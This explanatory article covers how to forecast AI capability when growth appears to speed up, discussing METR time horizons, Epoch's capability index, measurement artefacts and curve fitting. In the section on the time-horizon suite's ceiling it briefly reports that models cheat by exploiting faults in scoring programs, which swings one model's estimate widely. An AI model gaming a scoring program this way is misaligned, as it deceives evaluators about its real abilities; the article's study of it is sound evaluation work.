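# Forecasting technological progress when growth speeds up unexpectedly

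## What an upward bend in a capability curve is

Forecasters who use trend extrapolation draw a line through measurements of a technology taken at several dates and extend it into the future. This works as long as the process behind the measurements keeps its pace. An upward bend is a point where the pace increases, so later measurements stay above the old line. In its first months, a bend looks much like a lucky measurement or a one-time gain, and forecasters have to commit to a forecast before they can tell the difference.

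One example comes from artificial intelligence in late 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From GPT-4 in March 2023 onwards, record scores had risen along a roughly straight line, at about 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.6. This was four points above the line's 132.6, but still inside the band where Epoch would expect nine out of ten new record models to fall. In December it released o1, which scored 142.7, eight points above the line's 134.3 and well outside the band. Epoch drew this line afterwards, from models released up to February 2025, so a forecaster at the time would have had a slightly different line but faced the same problem.

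### Slope, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The slope of a trend is its yearly rate of progress on a stated scale, such as 6 ECI points a year. A fixed number of units per year describes many technologies badly because they grow exponentially, so their growth is usually measured by doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year has a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

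On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as long as the step from one hour to two. Exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, is a straight line on this scale, and the line's slope is the number of doublings per year. Doubling the slope halves the doubling time and squares the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every six months is multiplied by 4 in a year, while one that doubles every three months is multiplied by 16.

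An upward bend should concern forecasters when the curve departs from a line that had been straight on the scale in use. Exponential growth curves upwards from the start on an ordinary scale, and this should not surprise forecasters.

### Four readings of a surprise

A hypothetical technology scores 103, 106, 122, 126 and 143 at the start of years 0 to 4. The best straight line through these scores rises 10 points a year and reaches 140 at the start of year 4, and each score is two to four points off it. The technology then scores 150 in the middle of year 4 and 160 at the start of year 5, when the line predicts 145 and 150.

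The two new points may be noise, landing above an unchanged trend line by chance. They may reflect a level jump, a one-time rise after which progress continues at the old slope. They may mark a slope change, a lasting move from one constant slope to another at a date called the breakpoint. Or they may be the start of continuous acceleration, in which the slope itself keeps rising. Simple versions of these four explanations give the following forecasts for year 7, two years after the last measurement.

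| Reading | What happens from year 4 | Distance from the two new scores | Forecast for year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The old line holds | 5 and 10 points | 170 |
| Level jump | One rise of 7.5 points, then 10 a year | 2.5 and 2.5 points | 177.5 |
| Slope change | 20 points a year | 0 and 0 points | 200 |
| Continuous acceleration | The slope starts at 10 and grows by 20 each year | 2.5 and 0 points | 260 |

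A level jump, a slope change and continuous acceleration each fit the new scores about as well as the old line fitted the old ones. Noise fits worse, but a line fitted to five scattered points is uncertain enough that a ten-point miss is not very rare. Yet the highest and lowest forecasts for year 7 are 90 points apart, which is nine years of progress at the old slope. If the score were logarithmic, with every 10 points representing a doubling, the technology's capability in year 7 would be 1.7 times the old forecast after a level jump, 8 times after a slope change and 512 times under continuous acceleration.

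A run of new scores could begin to show which of the four readings is right, since they already imply values of 155, 162.5, 170 and 177.5 half a year after the last measurement. A forecaster who must answer now has only the two points and whatever is known about causes. A favourable set of test questions would produce noise. A new technique that developers can adopt only once would produce a level jump, while a lasting increase in research effort could change the slope. Continuous acceleration needs a self-reinforcing cause, such as a technology that speeds up its own development.

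The readings can also combine. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the curve that did best on most measures had both a level jump and a slope change. Continuous acceleration is a family of curves, and the steadily growing slope in the table is among the milder ones. A hyperbolic curve, which Epoch also tried, has the form a + b/(t₀ − t) and rises without limit as the date t₀ approaches. Any growth whose slope keeps rising on a logarithmic scale is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before.

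### The time horizon

All this requires a scale for comparing models released several years apart, and an ordinary AI test does not provide one. Models soon get nearly everything right, someone writes a harder test, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that nobody had a test with questions easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025.

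METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got around this by measuring tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take many hours. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, making over 800 attempts in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks.

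AI models then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and for each model Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the decline:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, and h and β are numbers fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. So h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. β sets how sharply the chance of success falls around that length. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, which usually differs from the time a person needs.

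The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. The chance of success is 80% where β × (log h − log t) equals ln 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. OpenAI's o3 has a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so a factor of five would give an 80% horizon of 22 minutes. The curve is symmetrical in log t, so o3 would still succeed at one in five tasks of about nine hours.

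The choice of percentage changes the level of the trend but has little effect on its slope. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. At that pace, the roughly fivefold gap between the two horizons means that a task length takes about sixteen months to go from 50% to 80% reliability. Forecasts of what AI can do half the time and what it can do dependably may therefore use the same slope but give quite different dates.

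METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. It has measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest, so the scale is least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for new models. The doubling time also depends on where the fit begins. It is 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

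The formula also assumes that every tenfold increase in task length is an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead fit a flexible curve to the data to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the flat range, a model's time horizon could grow a good deal with a modest gain in ability.

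### The ECI and Anthropic's version of it

The ECI does without human times and infers the difficulty of each test from the scores of the models that took it. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare pupils who sat different papers. The formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it, is

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and a the benchmark's own slope, a different thing from the slope of a trend over time. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula has the shape of the time-horizon curve, with two changes: difficulty is something the fit estimates, and the steepness belongs to the benchmark instead of the model.

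Epoch illustrates the effect of *a* with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, where *a* is 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, where *a* is 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes sharply between models near its difficulty level but barely between models far from it, while WeirdML distinguishes less sharply over a wider range.

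Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks into a single scale. Their scores on an old test and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so a model tested only on the new one can be compared with a model tested only on the old one. The research version of the index, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), joined 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The fit uses no release dates or figures for computing power, so if the scores rise in a straight line over time, that is not because the method assumed it.

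The scores alone don't determine the zero of the scale or the size of a point. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are doubled and every a is halved. Epoch fixes both the zero and the size of a point by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. A point is one twentieth of the distance between these two models. Neither has an error bar, because the uncertainty of every other model is uncertainty about its position relative to them.

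A rise of 14 points a year is therefore neither fast nor slow in itself. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that slopes are informative only when compared with each other. If Epoch had set GPT-5's score at 170, every slope would have doubled, but the ratio between any two would have stayed the same. When Epoch launched the index, it found that a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the time horizon would double every ten months if the index rose 6 points a year, and in a little over four months if it rose 14. This conversion is based on a correlation from one period, and the index's formula doesn't guarantee that it will last.

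Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs its own version of the index, the AECI. It uses the same kind of fit, again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, but applies it to internal benchmark results and can include unreleased models. The AECI can therefore track the frontier earlier than any public index, but outsiders cannot rebuild it from public scores, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with ECI values. The company estimates the error by repeating the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report released with the model, gives a score of 162.1, with a range from 158.0 to 167.3. Each update refits the whole scale, so older models' scores shift slightly, and a forecaster who combines scores from different reports may create a small bend that isn't real.

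### The bends of 2024 and 2025

Two suspected bends have made it urgent to choose between the four readings. One dates from 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues place the breakpoint in April 2024. The other concerns Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR dates the faster growth from October 2025, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and attributes most of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research.

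## How measurement can create or hide a bend

Both suspected bends are in scores, and a score's growth rate can change even when the technology's does not. The scale may turn equal improvements into larger score gains in one range than in another. The series may contain different kinds of models in different years, or the testers may have changed the test. A forecaster can check for all three problems before fitting a curve.

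### The choice of scale

A monotone transformation of a scale keeps the order of scores but can change the distances between them, so it can turn a straight line into a bent one. For example, Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, finds that every extra 6% of METR's tasks that models pass is associated with about one doubling of the time horizon. If a series of models passed 12 percentage points more of the tasks each year, its pass rate would rise in a straight line, while its time horizon would double about twice a year and curve upward on a linear scale.

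| Start of year | Tasks passed | Gain in the past year | 50% time horizon | Gain in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – | 15 minutes | – |
| 1 | 52% | 12 points | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 64% | 12 points | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 3 | 76% | 12 points | 16 hours | 12 hours |

For the same models on the same tasks, in the same order, progress looks steady if the forecaster plots the share of tasks passed, but appears to accelerate if they plot hours. Plotting the logarithm of the hours makes progress look steady again, but the forecaster needs a reason to prefer the logarithm.

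Whether progress is accelerating has a definite answer only on an interval scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, as on the Celsius scale. Lewis argues that no measure of general AI capability has this property. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, this single update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids that absurd result. Lewis also supports using it because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. Exponential growth in the horizon may therefore partly reflect how people's task times increase with difficulty, and the models' underlying ability may be growing linearly. But this is an interpretation, and the data fit either scale.

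The distances between models' ECI scores depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. On a benchmark with *a* equal to 1, the steps from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% all count as one unit of capability. Other S-shaped curves can fit the benchmark scores equally well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem, since even replacing the ECI scores with the models' ranks gives similar results.

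He is more worried about the benchmarks themselves, because people design them to distinguish between the models available at the time. Those released since 2024 mostly test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. In Epoch's fit, these benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. They may therefore have tilted the index towards those models' strengths, which would look like faster progress. METR's suite also combines different sets of tasks. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest come from a separate collection of longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement will look slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones. Lewis notes that METR's scores start rising faster at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks.

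The definition of a measure can even decide whether its growth is exponential. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to calculate the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This length doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and a hyperbola fitted it much better than an exponential. The reason is in the formula. Let h and β describe the model's success curve, as before, and h′ and β′ the testers' curve. The two curves cross at the task length t for which

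log t = log h + β′ × (log h − log h′) / (β − β′)

Recent models have longer 50% horizons than the testers, so the second term is positive. The testers' success falls more gently as tasks get longer, so β′ is smaller than β, but the models have been closing this gap. As the gap approaches zero, t grows without limit. Steady improvement in β can therefore produce a hyperbola even if the models keep improving at the same pace. The result also depends on weak data. METR's testers had little incentive to finish long tasks, and the evidence favoring a hyperbola is sensitive to which models the fit includes.

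The best reply to these doubts is that Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A peculiarity of one test would not show up in all three. However, all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. If Lewis is right that newer reasoning tests are steeper, the three measures could also share that distortion. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This is weak evidence against a general speed-up, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models and doesn't let models use external tools.

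Comparing companies at different stages can help show whether a bend comes from a seam in the scale or from a new technique. A seam sits at a particular score, so a company that is a year behind should show the bend about a year later, when its models reach that score. A new technique that every company adopts at once should bend all their curves on the same date, at different scores. The test is less clear when the technique takes a year to spread, because the company that is behind could then show the bend a year later under either explanation.

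### Which models are in the series

Forecasters usually fit a frontier series, which keeps only the models that set a record when released. Every score contains some error, and a model is more likely to set a record if the error raises its score. Records therefore tend to overstate capability, and they overstate it more when companies release more models. If two equally capable models come out, the higher score will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above their true capability, and with ten it will be 1.54 above. For an error with a standard deviation of 2 ECI points, going from two such models a year to ten would raise the record by about 2 points. This is a jump in level, but it can look like a change in slope if releases become more frequent over several years.

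Frequent releases also keep the public record more up to date. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average. Releasing every two months cuts that to one month. If the company's models improve by 14 ECI points a year, this change raises the score of its best available model by about 2.3 points on a typical day, even though the company is improving no faster.

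A series can also have gaps. METR warns readers not to treat its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as a complete record of the most capable models. A version from summer 2026 had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

A single company's curve can bend because the company is catching up. Suppose the frontier rises 14 points a year and a company starts 8 points behind. If it draws level within a year, it will have risen 22 points, more than one and a half times as much as the frontier, although the frontier hasn't sped up. *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration was catch-up. Comparing a company with others helps, but only if the figures use the same index and cover the same period. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal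 version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's public index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. Because the starting dates and the versions of the index differ, the gap of 2.4 points isn't evidence of a bend.

Models that companies haven't released can also change both the estimated acceleration and the shape of the curve. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times its earlier pace, and METR later put it at 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to its inclusion of new, unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could support a level jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, but that explanation no longer works when the internal models are included.

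Internal models are useful evidence, but companies have them for weeks or months before release. If a series dates older models by their release and the newest by when staff could first use them, the newest models move left on the graph and the curve gets steeper. When the trend is 15 points a year, dating a model two months earlier puts it 2.5 points higher relative to the trend.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index with different selections of models. Leaving out the smaller Sonnet models allowed a good fit with a jump at Mythos and a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Without the Mythos models as well, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos models alone gave 27 to 29. The lower line cannot keep rising faster for long without crossing the upper one, so at least one of these slopes must be temporary. dprkay suggests that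 the other models were catching up by learning from Mythos. All these selections still show a faster recent slope, but its size varies, and some of them need a jump as well.

A slow comparison period can also make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. According to Infobae, METR itself has cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

### A new test suite and a corrected formula

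In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53. The removed and redefined tasks generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured.

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
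|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old error ranges, but those for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which steepened the trend. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the original suite and 5.9 times on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also switched to different software for running the tests, but this accounted for little of the change.

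The new suite made the bend sharper but did not create it. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days, far below the long-run figure of 196, and the revision shortened it to 89 days. *METR Time Horizons* nevertheless treated the revision as evidence that AI was improving much faster, at about tenfold a year compared with about threefold before 2024.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the formula, which its researcher Alexander Barry explained (METR, 2026). The original fit penalized large values of β (a technique called regularization), which made every success curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task for a strong model and at a shorter task for a weak one, so the mistake had made the trend steeper. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third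 of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

Barry found that other choices had larger effects, especially on Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the end of the suite. METR estimated its horizon at almost 12 hours. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this is a better result. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50% later. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private lowered the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because this excluded a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry considers the high scores genuine.

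The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that four out of five single attempts by a person take between a third and three times the task's true length. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the models that can do them. By his rough calculation, correcting for this would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% but would make little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

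An error like this, which affects only the newest models, can create a bend. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic scale but doesn't change its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the slope, but he couldn't test this.

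### The ceiling of the time-horizon suite

To find a model's 50% horizon, testers need enough tasks that the model usually fails. METR was running out of these by early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added this result in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. Above 16 hours, the estimate therefore depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

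With so few tasks, the result depends heavily on how testers treat cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR's staff review suspicious attempts and change the score where necessary. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate of the horizon was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The lowest and highest figures are more than four doublings apart, or over a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. A forecaster could therefore use this one model to show either a slowdown or a dramatic acceleration.

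A ceiling can also hide a bend. Two models with true horizons of 40 and 100 hours might both be reported as "at least 16 hours", and a series that ends with such values can't show whether the pace has changed. Plotting the Mythos result at the model's release date will also underestimate progress because, as Barry points out, METR tested an early version that seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic released in April 2026.

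In November 2026, METR published longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a work week (roughly 40 hours) and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The 16 hours for Mythos Preview was a lower bound on a different suite, so the two figures don't belong on one trend line, and the rise between them combines progress with a change of test.

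The update also includes tasks that require judgement, which the original suite largely lacked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the work in AI research has no checkable answers, so a bend on tasks that have them may overstate any change in AI research as a whole.

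METR has repeatedly warned against reading too much into the horizon. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision. METR also compares the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, since someone familiar with the project would often be faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon can be very different in other fields, although METR found similar exponential trends there.

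### Checks before fitting a curve

When the test changes, a forecaster should fit separate trends to the same AI models' results on the old task suite and the new one. METR has published the data for both versions of Time Horizon, so anyone can do this for the models that appear in both. If the bend appears only on the new suite, the change of tasks is the likely cause. This check stops working once the newest models pass nearly everything on the old suite.

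Another useful check is to remove the highest point or recalculate it under another reasonable choice. The horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart, so the doubling time was about two months. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 drops to 431 minutes, while most models change by only 5% to 10%. If the horizon of Opus 4.5 stays near 293 minutes, the doubling time becomes four and a half months, which is close to the trend since 2023. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues more broadly that the error ranges are too wide to show changes over a few months, even though the trend over several years is clear.

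The forecaster can limit the effect of more frequent releases by keeping only the best model from each half-year and plotting it at its own release date. This stops a crowded recent period from dominating the fit, although luck will still tend to raise the best score of ten models more than the best score of two. Repeating the fit with one company's largest models reduces that problem, but brings back the risk of mistaking a company's catching up for acceleration. Public and internal models need separate fits that use the same rule for dates.

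A second measure can confirm a bend only if it uses different evidence. *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that converts Anthropic's index into time horizons of 30 to 40 hours. Any bend in the index will reappear in these horizons, because they come from the same scores. Two benchmark indices can also share tests, so a forecaster should identify those tests and refit each index without them. Evidence from outside the benchmarks is better still. METR's *Notes* lists one attempt to find some, in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in the dates of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

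## Extrapolating growth curves and estimating the error

After the data pass these checks, the forecaster still has to choose a curve to extend and estimate how far the forecast could miss. Even the right curve needs an error band, which is widest just after a break in the trend because the forecaster has only a few measurements of the new pace.

### The main families of curves

In the formulas below, h is a capability such as the time horizon, t is time, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates from the data.

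| Curve | Formula | Growth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | h = h₀ × e^(μt) | Constant doubling time | Keeps the same pace for ever |
| Logistic | h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | Almost exponential at first, slowing around the midpoint, L/2 | Levels off at L |
| Gompertz | h = L × e^(−b × e^(−ct)) | Each doubling takes longer than the last | Levels off at L |
| Double exponential | h = e^(a + b × e^(ct)) | The number of doublings per year grows exponentially | No ceiling, but finite on every date |
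| Hyperbolic | h = A / (t₁ − t)^q | Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last | Infinite at date t₁ |
| Wright's law | cost = B × Q^(−w) | Cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, Q, doubles | Depends on future production |

The logistic and Gompertz curves are S-curves, also called sigmoids, and suit processes that use something up. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic, which grows exponentially until few uninfected people remain. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane production. It doesn't include time as a variable, so a forecaster who wants the cost in a given year must first forecast production.

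Hyperbolic growth results when a technology speeds up its own development strongly enough. If h grows at a rate proportional to h², then q is 1 and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the latest doubling took six months, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and infinitely many fit into the next six months. No real capability becomes infinite, so the formula must stop describing the technology before t₁.

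The Gompertz curve and the double exponential are the same formula, log h = a + b × e^(ct), with different signs. Growth is explosive if b and c are both positive, and levels off at a ceiling if both are negative. Exponential growth is the borderline case as c approaches zero, so if the data lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a tiny change in the estimate of c can switch the forecast from explosive growth to a ceiling.

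For example, a horizon might start out doubling three times a year, and this pace might then rise by 10% a year, hold steady or fall by 10% a year. After one year, the horizon would have doubled about 3.2, 3.0 or 2.9 times respectively, a difference that METR's measurements are far too rough to detect. After five years, it would have doubled about 19.5, 15 or 11.8 times, and the highest of the three horizons would be about 200 times the lowest.

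### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

A logistic curve is an exponential multiplied by the unused share of the ceiling:

h = L × e^(k(t − t₀)) × (1 − h/L)

At 5% of the ceiling, the curve is only 5% below the exponential. At the midpoint it is half as high, a difference of one doubling. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is more than three and a half doublings wide, so a single measurement this imprecise could not distinguish the curve from the exponential even at the midpoint.

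The table follows three horizons that start at about one hour and at first double every four months.

| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 32 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

At month 16, a forecaster would have to tell the two curves apart by the difference between 13.8 and 16 hours. Even this overstates the available evidence, because a slightly longer estimate of the initial doubling time would account for much of the difference. Two years later, the curves differ by a factor of eleven.

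Far below the ceiling L, L and the midpoint t₀ affect the curve only through the product L × e^(−kt₀). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later therefore leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. Fitting software will still produce a value for L, but that value depends largely on noise in the last few measurements, so it drops sharply if the latest model disappoints and rises sharply if it does well. A forecaster can do better only by knowing the limit from another source, as an engineer can calculate the top speed of a type of jet engine.

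### Fitting an S-curve to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had reported that such a curve would reach its midpoint far in the future. The new fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, which had already passed, and Ge and colleagues argued that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

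The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its value at the midpoint. On METR's original suite, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 (August) one of 138 minutes, so a midpoint in June implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the fitted data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. Opus 4.6 then reached almost 12 hours on the revised suite, and even the lower end of its interval is above the ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this fit as its leading example of a plateau that forecasters announced too early.

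The logistic curve had looked good partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR uses the horizon's logarithm. On the raw scale, missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% is a 14-minute error, more than twice the horizon of the first GPT-4. The fit therefore depends mostly on the newest models, and the curve can be several times too high or too low for older ones without adding much to the total error. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not chosen its exponential to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they judged every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

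Their second model gives a reason to expect a plateau. It treats capability as a product:

h = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning, and each follows its own logistic curve. While r is small, the bracket stays near 1 and progress follows b. When r rises quickly, the whole curve can bend upwards. Once both b and r level off, growth ends unless developers find another multiplying factor. Ge and colleagues estimate that the base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would do so in June 2026.

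Older technologies provide some support for this picture. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, each of which reached its limit, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody paid for a new generation. According to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the doubling time for components on a chip lengthened from one year to 18 months and then to two years, a pattern that S-curves can describe.

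However, the second model's forecast was also too low. It stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026. At that pace, GPT-5's 138 minutes would have grown to about four hours by February 2026, a third of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The idea behind the model may still be right with other parameters or a third component, but this flexibility makes it hard to refute.

Curves that bend upwards have the same weakness. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves of different shapes to the results from Time Horizon 1.1. All four described the data about equally well, but their average forecasts for the 50% horizon were far apart.

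| Growth of the horizon | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law in time | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic on a logarithmic scale | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The error range of a single curve leaves out most of this disagreement. For the 125-year horizon, the exponential's 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033, which excludes the central forecasts of the other three curves. The same analysis included a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the author's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

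### How the error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a simple trend forecast should miss. They describe the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock n, whose standard deviation is K. The shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value. An ordinary regression line instead assumes that shocks wear off and that next year's value returns to the line. The random walk also works for a rising capability, with a positive μ.

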